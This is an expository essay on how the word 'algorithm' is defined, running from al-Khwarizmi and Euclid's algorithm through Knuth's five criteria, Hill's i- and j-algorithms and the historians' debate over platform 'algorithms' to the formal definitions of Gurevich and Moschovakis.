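# What Counts as an Algorithm, and Why Public Debate Has No Shared Definition

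## Where the word comes from and the ideas the debate relies on

Computer scientists ordinarily use the word "algorithm" to mean an exact step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Long division is one, and so is any method a computer follows to put a list of names in alphabetical order. Computer scientists have never agreed on a precise definition, though, and outside their field the word has come to mean something much broader. For example, the summary of *Wie Tiktok die sozialen Medien aufmischte* (2026), an article by the German broadcaster ntv on how TikTok changed social media, says that what counts at TikTok is the algorithm behind the short videos, not the videos themselves.

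A programmer and an ordinary newspaper reader will understand "algorithm" in that sentence differently, and neither is confused. The programmer has the technical sense in mind, an exact procedure that can be separated from any program or machine that carries it out. They will want to know which procedure is meant, because an app of that size runs a great many. One compresses the video, another encrypts the connection, and others pick out clips and put them in order. The newspaper reader has the system sense in mind, the whole working arrangement that decides what turns up on the phone. It includes the code, the data on what people watched, the settings, the staff who change the settings, and the company's aims.

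According to ntv, Silicon Valley responded to TikTok by copying it. A rival that copied TikTok's exact ranking procedure without its viewing records would have the algorithm in the technical sense, but its feed would be quite unlike TikTok's.

### The history of the word

The word "algorithm" comes from the name of Muhammad ibn Musa al-Khwarizmi, a mathematician who worked in Baghdad in the early ninth century and wrote a treatise on the Indian way of calculating. No copy of the Arabic original survives, but Latin translations from the twelfth century do. In *What's in a name?*, the historians De Mol and Bullynck (2021) explain how these translations turned his name into a noun. Medieval manuscripts typically opened with a word such as "dixit" (said) and the author's name, so this treatise opened with "dixit algorismus" (al-Khwarizmi said). Readers mistook the name for a title, and over time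 they forgot the man and used the word for the book's subject, decimal notation and the rules for calculating in it.

Donald Knuth, the computer scientist whose textbooks did much to fix the technical sense, recounts some of this history in InformIT's edition of *The Art of Computer Programming*. In the Middle Ages, abacists computed on the abacus, while algorists used Arabic numerals, a method called "algorism". By the Renaissance nobody was sure where the word came from. Some linguists derived it from Greek words for "painful" and "number", and others traced it to a King Algor of Castile. This guesswork also produced the "th" in the modern spelling, through confusion with the Greek root of "arithmetic".

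For a long time the word "algorithm" had little to do with procedures in general. *Algorithms* (2016), a post by the linguist Mark Liberman on the blog Language Log, quotes an English dictionary of 1658 that defines it as the art of reckoning with ciphers. A German mathematical lexicon of 1747 gives its meaning as addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the dispute over whether Newton or Leibniz had invented the calculus, J. K. Hauff credited Newton with the method and Leibniz with the algorithm, by which he meant something like the notation used to apply the method.

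"Algorithm" came to mean a step-by-step procedure in the nineteenth century. A mathematics course from 1836 uses the phrase "Horner's algorithm", and by 1950, according to Knuth, people mostly met the word in the phrase "Euclid's algorithm". Webster's New World Dictionary still did not list it in 1957. Logicians knew the word, and Alonzo Church used it in a 1936 paper on what can be calculated, but the people who ran the first large computing machines generally said "method" instead.

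That changed from 1958, when an international group of mathematicians and programmers designed the programming language ALGOL, short for "algorithmic language". The Germans in the group had wanted a term that distinguished the mathematical solution to a problem from the program in machine code. In 1960 the *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of a professional society of computer scientists, opened a section for publishing algorithms. Knuth chose "analysis of algorithms" as the subject of his series. De Mol and Bullynck searched the publications of the period and found that "algorithm" was common in the society's journals but rare in the trade magazine *Datamation*, where "software" became popular. They think academics promoted "algorithm" because they wanted a name for a science, while the service industry promoted "software" because it wanted a name for a product.

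The word was extended to whole platforms later and in stages, though the two historians are more tentative about this period because they had only skimmed their data. Engineers began writing about "scheduling algorithms" in operating systems around 1970. During the 1970s and 1980s, some research communities used the word for any method that someone had programmed, and from there it spread to "Google's algorithm" and "Facebook's algorithm".

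By 2016 Liberman thought the word's meaning was changing. He took the presenters of a BBC World Service programme, *Algorithms: Should We Worry?*, to mean by "algorithm" "one of the mysterious and scary AI programs that are invading our lives". He pointed out that there are algorithms in everything a computer does, down to sensing a key press. That is true of the technical sense, but that sense is fairly recent. For most of its history the word meant arithmetic with numerals, so appealing to the original meaning will not help either side.

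### Euclid's algorithm, and four things that share its name

Euclid's algorithm is the example through which the word reached the twentieth century, and it is still the best one to think with. It finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, the largest number that divides both without a remainder. The algorithm first divides the larger number by the smaller. If the remainder is zero, the smaller number is the answer. Otherwise, it replaces the larger number with the smaller and the smaller with the remainder, then divides again.

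With 1071 and 462 it goes like this:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The remainders are 147, 21 and 0, and the answer is 21.

The method works because each division preserves the common divisors. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides 147, the remainder after subtracting two 462s from 1071. Conversely, any number that divides both 462 and 147 also divides 1071. So the pair 462 and 147 has the same common divisors as the original pair, and so does the next pair, 147 and 21. Since 21 divides 147, it is the greatest common divisor. The remainder shrinks every time, so the divisions must eventually end.

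People use "Euclid's algorithm" loosely for at least four things, and much of the later argument turns on keeping them apart.

The first idea is the **function**, which matches inputs to outputs without specifying how to compute the outputs. For example, the greatest-common-divisor function matches 1071 and 462 with 21, and 119 and 544 with 17.

A **procedure** is a method for computing a function, and one function can have many procedures. For 1071 and 462, one could start at 462 and count down, testing each number until one divides both, which would happen at 21, on the 442nd try. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger until the two were equal. His method takes eleven subtractions for these numbers, while the modern version takes three divisions.

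Counting down is clearly a different procedure from Euclid's. It is harder to decide whether Euclid's method, which uses subtraction, and the modern version, which uses division, are one procedure or two. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, call the matter debatable. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who has not learned to divide can carry it out, which suggests that they are two procedures. Yet most mathematicians would call either one "the Euclidean algorithm", and they usually state the division version, which Euclid did not write. Knuth considers a smaller change, an opening step that swaps the two numbers if they are in the wrong order, and judges that it would make "no essential change in the algorithm". Most readers will agree, though it is not obvious what rule they are applying.

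A **program** is a procedure written in a particular language for a particular kind of machine. Writing one requires decisions that Euclid never faced. C programmers, for example, have to decide how large a number the program can hold, while Python programmers do not. People generally agree that two programs can differ in many such details and still express the same procedure.

Finally, a **run** is a single execution of the program on one machine with one pair of inputs. The run on 1071 and 462 takes three divisions. Knuth's run on 119 and 544 takes five, the first of which only swaps the numbers. A power cut can ruin a run even if nothing is wrong with the program.

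Specialists switch between these all the time. One commenter on Language Log objected that algorithms no more perform tasks than a cake recipe bakes a cake. Liberman replied with phrases from the research literature, among them "the new algorithm solved the problem in 0.11 seconds". The 0.11 seconds is how long a program took to run on some machine, and nobody in the field is misled. Switching does more harm when something has gone wrong and people want to know what. Suppose someone needed the least common multiple of 1071 and 462 and got 21. They asked for the wrong function, the greatest common divisor, and Euclid's algorithm, the program and the computer all worked correctly.

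### What the Turing machine settles

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that imitates a clerk calculating with pencil and paper, using only the simplest actions. It has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a fixed alphabet, and the tape never runs out. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table of rules lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. If the machine halts, the answer is on the tape, but on some inputs it may never halt.

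A Turing machine is a model of computation, a mathematical description of an idealised machine and the steps it can take. The Church–Turing thesis, in the common wording given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A computation is effective if a person could do it by following definite instructions, without any ingenuity, given as much paper and time as needed.

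Much of the evidence for the Church-Turing thesis is that logicians and engineers have devised many general models of computation, from Church's lambda calculus to modern programming languages, and all of them compute exactly the same functions (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022, *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*). Turing also argued from the limits of the clerk, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance and be in only finitely many distinguishable states of mind. Logicians still dispute whether anyone could strictly prove the thesis, because it equates an intuitive idea with a formal one.

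The thesis concerns functions, the first of the four things above, though readers often take it to cover more. If a clerk can compute a function, some Turing machine can compute it too, but the machine need not use the clerk's method. Boker and Dershowitz say explicitly that the thesis is not meant to capture the algorithm itself.

Suppose someone programs both the subtraction and division versions of Euclid's method on a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, so that five is five strokes. The natural way to divide rows of strokes is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the two versions disappears, as Blass and colleagues observe. The machine computes the right function either way, but its program no longer shows whether there were two procedures. For the same reason, nobody can settle what "TikTok's algorithm" is by pointing out that a Turing machine could compute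 the order of the videos.

### Training, models and thresholds

Whoever devised Euclid's procedure understood why it worked. Much of what newspapers call an algorithm today is instead produced by machine learning. A toy spam filter can show the parts of that process.

Suppose the filter scores each message by multiplying the number of links in it by one number, multiplying the number of earlier messages between the user and the sender by another, and adding the results. If the score is above 3, the message goes to the spam folder. The two multipliers are the weights, and both start at zero.

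Now the filter works through examples that a person has already labelled. It changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. If it misses a spam message, it adds that message's two counts to the two weights. If it flags a genuine message, it subtracts them. The first example is spam, with four links and no earlier messages. It scores 0, so the filter misses it and the weights become 4 and 0. The second is genuine, with two links and three earlier messages. It scores 8, so the filter wrongly flags it and the weights become 2 and −3. On a second pass, the spam scores 8 and the genuine message scores −5. The filter now classifies both correctly, so training stops.

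The rule about adding and subtracting is the training algorithm, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers to fit example data. It is short, like Euclid's. It produces the trained model, which is a fixed calculation of twice the number of links minus three times the number of earlier messages. The 2 and the −3 came from the examples, not from a programmer, and different examples would have produced different numbers.

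The 3, however, is the threshold, which somebody chose. The system treats any score above it as a "yes". A new message with three links and one earlier exchange scores exactly 3 and reaches the inbox. If somebody lowered the threshold to 2, the same message would go to spam, even though the training algorithm and the trained model had not changed.

Large models have billions of weights and subtler rules for adjusting them, but they divide into the same parts. A trained network multiplies and adds in a definite order, as the toy filter does, and a person with enough paper could follow along. Another commenter on Language Log was therefore wrong to argue that such systems are no longer algorithmic in the traditional sense because they do not reach their results through a series of discrete steps. But the commenter was right that a bad result is hard to explain, because a person could not point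 to any one step as the reason for it.

On the textbook view, an algorithm is a finite, exact procedure that ends with a result, so the spam filter's training rule is one algorithm and its scoring sum is another. People who take the mathematical view think a formal definition can capture at least some kinds of algorithm, much as Turing captured what a clerk can compute. On the system view, the word should name the whole arrangement, including the labelled messages and whoever chose the number 3. On the effects view, public rules should depend on what the system does to people, in this case whose mail goes missing, regardless of what it is called.

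## The textbook definition: a finite, exact procedure that ends

Donald Knuth gives the best-known statement of the textbook view in the opening section of *The Art of Computer Programming*. He first describes an algorithm loosely, as something much like a recipe, method or routine that sets out a limited set of rules giving the operations for solving one type of problem. He then adds five features that set algorithms apart: finiteness, definiteness, input, output and effectiveness.

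### Knuth's five criteria

Finiteness means that an algorithm always stops after a finite number of steps. Euclid's algorithm meets this requirement because the remainder shrinks every time. A shop assistant's routine of serving a customer and then waiting for the next does not, because its steps are clear but there is no last one. Knuth calls a procedure that has the other features but may never end a "computational method". One kind is the "reactive process", which keeps responding to its surroundings, as an autopilot's control loop does.

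Euclid also gave a geometrical version of his method for whole numbers, which looks for the longest length that fits a whole number of times into each of two lines. For the side and diagonal of a square no such length exists, so the subtracting never ends. The geometrical version is therefore only a computational method, although its steps are nearly the same as those of the whole-number algorithm.

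Definiteness means that every step has one exact meaning in every case. Recipes often fail this requirement. Knuth notes that a "dash" of salt has an accepted size, less than an eighth of a teaspoon, but the cook still has to guess whether it goes on top or on the side. Arithmetic steps can also be indefinite for some numbers. "Divide m by n and keep the remainder" has one meaning when m and n are positive whole numbers, but it has no meaning when n is zero.

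Knuth allows an algorithm to have no inputs, but any inputs it does have must come from specified sets of objects. The instruction "Put each photograph in the album for its year" breaks down at the first undated photograph because it doesn't specify that the photographs must be dated. An algorithm must also have at least one output, a result that stands in a specified relation to the inputs. Twenty press-ups followed by twenty sit-ups is an exact routine that ends, but it has no such result.

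Effectiveness means that a person with pencil and paper could, in principle, do each operation exactly and in a finite time. The instruction "Buy the ticket that will win tonight's lottery" is clear but not effective, because nobody can do it. Knuth gives the example of a step that depends on whether 4 is the largest n for which wⁿ + xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. That step is precise, but it is not effective until somebody has a procedure for answering the question. Division is effective for whole numbers, but not for the lengths of physical lines, which nobody can write down exactly.

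A procedure can meet all five criteria without being useful. Knuth's example is an algorithm that determines whether White can always win at chess, which takes so long to run that he thought it a safe bet nobody alive would learn the answer. Many useful procedures also fail some of the criteria. In one exercise, Knuth asks readers to show that his own "Procedure for Reading This Set of Books" fails at least three.

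Knuth concedes that a mathematician would find this definition a shaky foundation, and he closes, in InformIT's edition, with a version in set theory. It has four parts: a set of possible states, the states that count as inputs, the states that count as outputs, and a rule that leads from each state to the next and leaves outputs unchanged. For Euclid's algorithm, the states record the current pair of numbers, the remainder and the step. Starting from 1071 and 462, nine applications of the rule lead to the output, 21. A method defined this way is an algorithm if every input leads to an output, and otherwise it is only a computational method.

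This version leaves out effectiveness, so the rule could reach the right answer in one step that no one knows how to perform. Knuth restores the criterion by restricting the states to strings of letters and the steps to finding one string inside another and replacing it.

### Looser and stricter wordings

Other definitions require less. *The Role of Algorithms in Computing*, the first chapter of a widely used textbook by Thomas Cormen and his co-authors, informally defines an algorithm as "any well-defined computational procedure" that takes some value or values as input and produces some as output. This definition keeps definiteness, input and output, but it includes effectiveness only to the extent that the word "computational" implies it, and it does not require the procedure to stop. A later edition adds that the output must come in a finite amount of time. Read literally, the definition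 is also stricter than Knuth's on one point, because it requires input and so excludes a procedure that simply prints the first hundred prime numbers.

The computer scientist Robin Hill collects several older definitions in *What an Algorithm Is* (2016). The logician Stephen Kleene's definition includes all of Knuth's criteria in substance. People follow the instructions mechanically, "like robots", and after finitely many steps they have the answer and can tell that the work is over. Kleene also required the instructions themselves to be finite in length. The Soviet mathematicians Markov and Nagorny required only a prescription that uniquely determines the course of certain constructive processes. Their definition includes definiteness, and perhaps effectiveness, but it allows a process that runs for ever.

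William Rapaport, who taught the philosophy of computer science at the University at Buffalo, combined the older definitions and added a goal for the procedure and a person or machine to carry it out. The steps need only be unambiguous to that person or machine. "Toss lightly until mixture is crumbly" fails Knuth's test because a computer could not follow it, though Knuth grants that a trained chef can. Under Rapaport's definition, the recipe might be an algorithm for the chef but too vague to be one for a beginner.

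In the University at Buffalo's *Position Paper #2* (2022), Rapaport also set his students a puzzle about Knuth's criteria. The argument assumes that programming languages exist to express algorithms and that a Turing machine can do whatever any program does. But cash machines, airline reservation systems and operating systems never finish, so they break Knuth's finiteness rule. The argument concludes that they do not implement Turing machines and that what they do is not computable, which cannot be right, since cash machines work.

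One fault is that a Turing machine need not halt, so it could still run a program that never ends. The other is the assumption that every program must express an algorithm because programming languages exist to express algorithms. Knuth agrees that people design computer languages for specifying algorithms, but he defines a program more broadly, as the expression of a *computational method* in such a language, which can include the cash machine's program. Much of the software people use every day is therefore outside the textbook definition of an algorithm.

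### Hill's definition for the public

Hill wanted a definition that computer scientists could use with everybody else. She had noticed that the press called any decision process, however vague, an algorithm, and she imagined a student of algorithms whose relative asks over dinner, "Are you figuring out how to track me?" She thought the mathematicians' formal definitions would not help that relative. She also wanted citizens to be able to ask good questions. For example, PageRank, the procedure behind Google's early search engine, scores a web page by the scores of the pages that link to it. Somebody who understands what an algorithm is will ask where the first scores came from.

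She defines an algorithm as "a finite, abstract, effective, compound control structure", given as commands, that accomplishes a purpose under stated conditions. Binary search is an example. To find a name in an alphabetical list, look at the middle entry. If the name comes earlier, discard that entry and everything after it. If the name comes later, discard that entry and everything before it. Repeat until you find the name or no entries are left. In a list of a thousand names, this takes at most ten looks.

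The procedure is abstract because it exists apart from any particular copy and works on any such list. It is effective because it calls for no judgment. A "compound control structure" is a set of organised steps that change one state into another. The purpose is to find the name, and the condition is that the list is already in order, since the same steps can miss a name on a jumbled list. By "finite", Hill means only that somebody could write the procedure down in a finite space, whereas Knuth's finiteness requires it to stop. Hill's definition still requires the procedure to stop, because an endless one would never accomplish its purpose.

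For Hill, a set of instructions is not an algorithm if people can follow it well or badly. This excludes recipes, and also instructions for changing a tyre, because "tighten the lug nuts" leaves the driver to decide how tight is tight enough. She accepts tax-form instructions, at least ideally, and the old compass-and-straightedge construction for halving an angle. Knuth's effectiveness criterion, read strictly, would rule out that construction because it works on physical lines. Hill also excludes complete shop-till systems and flight simulators because they run continuously, are too complex, and have names that do not bring any specific method to mind.

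The phrase "compound control structure" probably wouldn't help the public much. Hill seems aware of this, because she says that no definition is enough without examples, and her examples are clearer than the definition.

### Why Hill says a Turing machine is not an algorithm

Many computer scientists would say that an algorithm is a Turing machine. Hill disagrees. In more than thirty years of teaching, she had never written a Turing machine for binary search, and she graded students' programs by comparing them with the idea of binary search. Many machines carry out that idea, including clumsy ones that move values around needlessly, and nobody has a general method for identifying them all. She also argues that "binary search" can't be the name of a set of machines that belongs to it alone, since one machine can perform binary search and then sort a list.

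Hill argues that an algorithm must be a set of instructions to do something. A Turing machine, as mathematicians define it, is a set of states, symbols and rules, and in a later post for the *Communications of the ACM* blog she writes that it "just sits there". She excludes the usual definition of the factorial for the same reason. Under that definition, the factorial of 0 is 1 and the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, which describes a number without instructing anyone to calculate it.

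This is the weakest part of her case. A sheet of commands also does nothing until somebody follows it, and anyone can read a line in a Turing machine's table as a command, such as "in this state, on seeing this symbol, write that one and move left." Hill admits that the reasoning from grammar to algorithms is stretched and says that somebody should think about it more. The argument from purpose is stronger. A table of rules does not include what the machine is for or which inputs it suits, and people who teach binary search always explain both.

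### I-algorithms and j-algorithms

In *Misnomer and Malgorithm*, also for the *Communications* blog, Hill (2021) criticizes public usage more sharply and gives the two meanings different names. An *i-algorithm* (i for "imperative structure") is a procedure such as binary search. A *j-algorithm* (j for "judge") is what the public has in mind, a mysterious agent that rules on parole requests and loan applications, often poorly. A j-algorithm is roughly an i-algorithm sold and used as a package with data or a decision tree.

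Scientists tolerate other words that have both a technical and a popular meaning, but Hill thinks this case is worse because the two meanings contradict each other on the point that matters. An i-algorithm involves no judgment, whereas people think judgment is all a j-algorithm does. She objects even to programmers who promise to "make the algorithm more fair". She argues that the i-algorithm is already as free of prejudice as a can opener, and that any unfairness comes from how people chose the data and the features to extract from it, programmed the ranking, and decided to use the result.

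She lists the harms of confusing the two. People expect a system with more data or more rules to acquire good sense, so they rely on it where they need an expert. The people who build, sell, choose and accept the system gain an excuse. The confusion also makes hasty judgment look like a new problem, although firms of middle-class white men were hiring other middle-class white men long before they used software to do it. Her preferred remedy for many of these systems is not to use them.

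The can opener comparison works for binary search, which finds the same entry whoever is looking. It is less convincing when a person has to choose among i-algorithms, because some are a poor choice for some jobs. Hill could answer, without contradiction, that the fault then lies with whoever chose, but then someone could know that an i-algorithm is neutral and still not know whether it was right to use it.

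### The historians' dispute

Computing historians had the same argument in October 2021 on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group within the Society for the History of Technology. Paul Ceruzzi's message, *How Social Media's Giant Algorithm Shapes our Feeds* (2021), took its title from an article in that day's *Washington Post*. The article described Facebook's algorithm as a system that decides a post's position from predictions about each user. Ceruzzi thought this sounded like complex software, something like the monster in the film *The Blob*, and unlike anything Knuth had defined. He asked his colleagues whether they should be bothered.

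Kimon Keramidas of New York University thought the word had evolved, and added that Facebook's system did meet the textbook definition because the company fed in data and got exactly the results it wanted. He was partly right. Knuth's criteria set no limit on size, so a complex system can still qualify. A single ranking of one user's posts, with every setting fixed, takes specified inputs, follows exact steps, and ends with an ordered list. But the criteria don't depend on whether Facebook gets the results it wants, and the system the *Post* was writing about also includes the staff who keep changing the settings.

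Allan Olley compared the problem to the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap. He suggested that PageRank began as a proper algorithm in Knuth's sense, but Google kept adding to it, partly to defeat people who were gaming it, until it was a heap of algorithms with a singular name. Maarten Bullynck, one of the two historians who traced the word's history, distinguished the standard calculation that underlies Google's ranking from the choices that shape its input. The calculation runs on a large table of numbers, and the choices of what goes into the table and how much each entry counts are economic and social.

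In *What algorithms are and are not*, Haigh (2021) describes a media scholar who wrote a book about algorithms and their bad effects. The scholar's examples included "the Black–Scholes algorithm", which traders use to price options. Haigh objected that Black–Scholes is a formula. A formula specifies what has to be true of the answer, whereas an algorithm is a way of getting the answer. The scholar replied that he had his own definition and did not care what computer scientists thought. This reminded Haigh of Humpty Dumpty, for whom words meant whatever he chose.

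The formula itself shows what Haigh meant. For an option to buy a share at a fixed price on a fixed date, the option's price C is

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

Here S is today's share price, K the fixed price, r the interest rate and T the time left. The numbers d₁ and d₂ depend on these and on how much the share price tends to swing, and N(d) is the area under the bell curve to the left of d. The formula does not include a method for finding that area, and ordinary arithmetic can only approximate it.

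Two clerks can use the same formula to price an option but follow different algorithms. Suppose the stock price S and the strike price K are both 100, the interest rate is 5 per cent, the option has a year to run and annual volatility is 20 per cent. Then d₁ is 0.35 and d₂ is 0.15. One clerk approximates the area under the normal curve between zero and each d as a single trapezoid and gets a price of 10.33. The other adds up the first three terms of a power series for the same area and gets 10.45, which is correct to the penny.

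The line between a formula and an algorithm is harder to see when the formula leaves no difficult steps to work out. The steps for computing the spam filter's scoring sum are almost obvious from the formula, and few people would object to calling it an algorithm. The question was already being discussed in 1966, when *Communications of the ACM* published a letter titled "'Algorithm' and 'Formula'", which appears on the University at Buffalo's *What Is an Algorithm?* reading list.

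Ramesh Subramanian asked Haigh about procedures that use randomness, as many machine-learning methods do. Haigh replied that a procedure that gives different outputs for the same input is still an algorithm, and that computer scientists have had the term "nondeterministic" for such cases since 1967. Today they more often say "randomised". A procedure can specify a coin toss exactly even though nobody knows how the coin will land.

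### The case for holding the line, and the objection

The technical definition lets people find the part that went wrong. Keramidas had argued that even alphabetical order could be political, because in a society that favoured people with names early in the alphabet, sorting names would also sort people by class. Haigh accepted this point about the order but denied that it applied to the algorithm. Programmers have many sorting algorithms, which differ in speed and memory use but all put names in the same order. Blaming Tony Hoare, who invented Quicksort, would be a mistake, because the order originally came from the codes that computers use for letters.

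Haigh makes the same argument about Facebook. If its feed rewards posts that provoke strong emotions, the most likely cause is a weighting that managers and data scientists chose, because engineers would not want to rewrite the code to try each new weighting. An investigator who uses "algorithm" in the technical sense will find that the ranking procedure works correctly and then ask who set the weights, which someone who calls the whole system "the algorithm" may not ask because they think they have already found the cause.

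The difference between a formula and an algorithm also matters in practice. Public-key encryption, which protects messages online, depends on problems that are easy to state and whose solutions are easy to check, but that nobody can solve by trying every possibility. If having the equation meant having an algorithm to solve it, attackers could break the encryption.

In 1994 Knuth wrote to the US patent commissioner to object to the courts' attempts to separate mathematical algorithms from nonmathematical ones. He called the distinction senseless, because every algorithm is as mathematical as anything could be, and compared patents on algorithms to patents on individual words. Knuth (2009) sent the letter again, to the president of the European Patent Office. His argument works only if "algorithm" has its technical sense. An abstract procedure may well belong to everybody, but the same claim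 would be implausible for TikTok, which includes servers and staff.

But people, including engineers, already use the word more broadly. As Bullynck reminded the list, the word had changed its meaning before, and the "scheduling algorithms" of the 1970s were already formulae with adjustable settings, not procedures in Knuth's sense. Another historian, Paul Edwards, usually saw no reason to correct popular usage. He worried only when people used "the algorithm" to mean big technology companies, or human decisions that had biased the training data.

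A weaker version of Haigh's case still holds after the objection. It requires people to have separate words for the procedure, the settings, the data and the whole system, but "algorithm" need not be the word for the procedure. Using it that way would be convenient, since computer scientists have no other short name for the procedure. The media scholar could have kept his definition if he had also kept a way to tell an equation from a method of solving it. Hill's i and j are an attempt to supply the missing words, and she acknowledges that the search for agreed names continues.

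## The search for a mathematical definition

Several logicians have looked for a definition of "algorithm" that is firmer than Knuth's five criteria, like the one Turing gave for "computable function". Yuri Gurevich and Yiannis Moschovakis have led the two best-known attempts since the mid-1980s. Both reject the obvious candidate, the Turing machine, but disagree about what to use instead.

### Why a Turing machine is not enough

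In *What is an algorithm?*, Gurevich (2011) uses palindromes (words such as "level" that read the same forward and backward) to show how much the Church–Turing thesis leaves open.

A Turing machine with two tapes can test whether a word is a palindrome in three passes. It copies the word onto the second tape, returns the first head to the start, and then moves the two heads in opposite directions, comparing letters. A word of 1,000 letters takes about 3,000 steps. A machine with one ordinary tape has to read and erase the first letter, move to the far end, check and erase the last letter, and move back, repeating this until the word is used up. This takes about half a million steps for the same word. Doubling the word's length roughly quadruples the time on one tape but only doubles it on two. A single tape with two or more dimensions helps a little, but the time still grows in proportion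 to n²/log n, where n is the number of letters.

Both machines compute the same function, but the one-tape machine cannot follow the two-tape procedure step for step, because it would then be just as fast. So a model of computation can compute every computable function without being able to express every algorithm.

Adding a second tape solves the palindrome problem, but a Turing machine still handles only one symbol per tape at a time, and most procedures work on larger objects. Euclid's algorithm takes the remainder of two numbers in a single step, and a ruler-and-compass construction draws a whole circle. Gurevich points out in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000) that a Turing machine may have to move its head back and forth along the tape to imitate one such step. It cannot imitate drawing the circle, because an arbitrary length cannot be written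 on the tape.

### Gurevich's three postulates

Gurevich moved from mathematics to computer science in 1982. While teaching a programming language, he noticed that different compilers (programs that translate code for a machine) interpreted the language differently. He began to wonder what exactly a program means, and looked for an idealised machine that could follow any algorithm at the algorithm's own level of detail.

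He started with what he calls sequential algorithms, roughly the kind people used from antiquity to the 1950s. They go one step at a time, do a limited amount of work in each step, and leave nothing to chance or outside help. Euclid's algorithm is one. Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, writes it as a single instruction to repeat until nothing changes: if b is greater than 0, replace a with b and, at the same moment, replace b with the remainder of a divided by b; otherwise, set d to a. With 1071 and 462 it runs like this:

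| | a | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1071 | 462 | empty |
| Step 1 | 462 | 147 | empty |
| Step 2 | 147 | 21 | empty |
| Step 3 | 21 | 0 | empty |
| Step 4 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The two values have to be replaced at the same moment, because a machine that replaced a first and b afterwards would divide 462 by 462, get a remainder of 0, and wrongly return 462 as the answer. Knuth's set-theoretic version took nine steps for the same numbers, because he counts taking the remainder, testing it and moving the numbers along as separate steps. Both counts are correct, since in Gurevich's theory whoever describes the algorithm decides how much goes into a step.

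Gurevich argues that every sequential algorithm satisfies three postulates. Under the postulate of *sequential time*, an algorithm has a set of states, some of which are starting states, and a fixed rule that leads from each state to the next. For Euclid's algorithm, each row of the table is a state, the top row is a starting state, and the instruction is the rule. Knuth's definition has much the same parts, but Gurevich does not require the process to end. His example is the sieve of Eratosthenes, which goes on producing prime numbers forever. Much of what Knuth set aside as a mere "computational method" can therefore be an algorithm for Gurevich.

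In the postulate of *abstract state*, Gurevich takes a state to be a structure in the logician's sense, a collection of objects with named operations on them. For Euclid's algorithm, the objects include the whole numbers, and the names include a, b, d, 0, "greater than" and "remainder". A step can change what a, b and d stand for, but it cannot add objects to the collection. Only the relations between the objects matter. If somebody replaced every number with its Roman numeral and adjusted the operations to match, the algorithm would have to go through matching steps. Euclid's algorithm meets this requirement, but a rule such as "stop if a is written with a 7" would not, unless "written with a 7" were itself one of the named operations.

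A state of Euclid's algorithm therefore holds an infinite amount of information, since it includes the remainder for every pair of numbers. The postulate of *bounded exploration* limits how much of it a step can use by requiring that a fixed, finite list of expressions determine what the step does. Gurevich and Yavorskaya (2022), in *A more abstract bounded exploration postulate*, restate the condition precisely. If Δ(X) is the set of changes the algorithm makes in state X, there must be a finite list T such that Δ(X) = Δ(Y) whenever every expression in T has the same value in states X and Y. For Euclid's algorithm, the list can be a, b, d, 0, "b is greater than 0" and "the remainder of a divided by b", however large the numbers are.

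Gurevich gives the example of a procedure that checks, in a single step, whether any point in a network has no connections. It fails this test because, although it changes only one value, a yes or a no, it has to look at every point, so no fixed list will do for all networks. Gurevich and Yavorskaya describe a procedure that looks very simple but also fails. There are two objects, one of them marked, and each step moves the mark to the other object. The procedure fails because no expression refers to "the other one". Adding an operation that leads from each object to its partner solves the problem. Gurevich says that the first two postulates occurred to him right away and that this one took him years.

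He then defines an *abstract state machine*. Its states are structures of the kind just described, and its programs have only three kinds of instruction: change a value, choose between instructions with "if" and "else", and carry out a fixed number of instructions at once. He proves in the 2000 paper that for every algorithm that meets the three postulates, there is an abstract state machine with the same states and starting states, and the same next step from each state.

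The proof relies on T being a finite list, so there are only finitely many patterns of which expressions on it are equal. The pattern determines what the algorithm does next, and every value the algorithm writes in that step is the value of some expression on the list. So one can write a program with an "if" for each pattern, followed by the changes that go with it. For Euclid's algorithm, the only equality that matters is whether b equals 0, which gives the two halves of the instruction above.

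The theorem applies to anything that meets the postulates. It is a further claim that every ordinary step-by-step algorithm meets them, and that claim has much the same standing as the Church–Turing thesis. His evidence is that people have used these machines for decades to describe real programs and languages. The claim looks strong for the kind of procedure Knuth had in mind, but it was less clear for procedures that call copies of themselves.

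### Moschovakis's recursive equations

Moschovakis, a logician at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks that a machine is the wrong kind of object to be an algorithm. In *What Is an Algorithm?* (2001), Moschovakis argues from mergesort, a standard way to put a list in order. Two equations describe the sorting:

- sort(u) = u, if the list u has at most one item
- sort(u) = merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u)), otherwise

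Merging combines two sorted lists by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. To sort 5, 2, 7, 1, one splits the list into 5, 2 and 7, 1, sorts these into 2, 5 and 1, 7, and merges them into 1, 2, 5, 7. That takes five comparisons, one to sort each half and three to merge them.

The equations imply that merge sort needs at most k × 2ᵏ comparisons to sort 2ᵏ items. A single item needs none, so the limit holds when k is 0. Merging takes fewer comparisons than there are items, because each comparison puts one item in place and the last item needs none. If the limit holds for 2ᵏ items, sorting twice as many takes at most k × 2ᵏ comparisons for each half, plus fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ for the merge, which comes to less than (k + 1) × 2ᵏ⁺¹. The limit therefore holds for every k, so a list of 1,024 items never needs more than 10,240 comparisons.

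Moschovakis concludes that mergesort is a single object determined by its equations, and that machines merely implement it and inherit properties such as the limit on comparisons. If mergesort were itself a machine, he argues, it would be unclear which one, since one machine sorts the left half first, another the right half, and a third sorts both at once. Picking one would be arbitrary, and it would be unhelpful because people want the limit to hold for all of them. Defining mergesort as whatever these machines have in common is no better, since the only obvious description of what they share is that they all carry out mergesort. The limit is also proved without referring to any machine.

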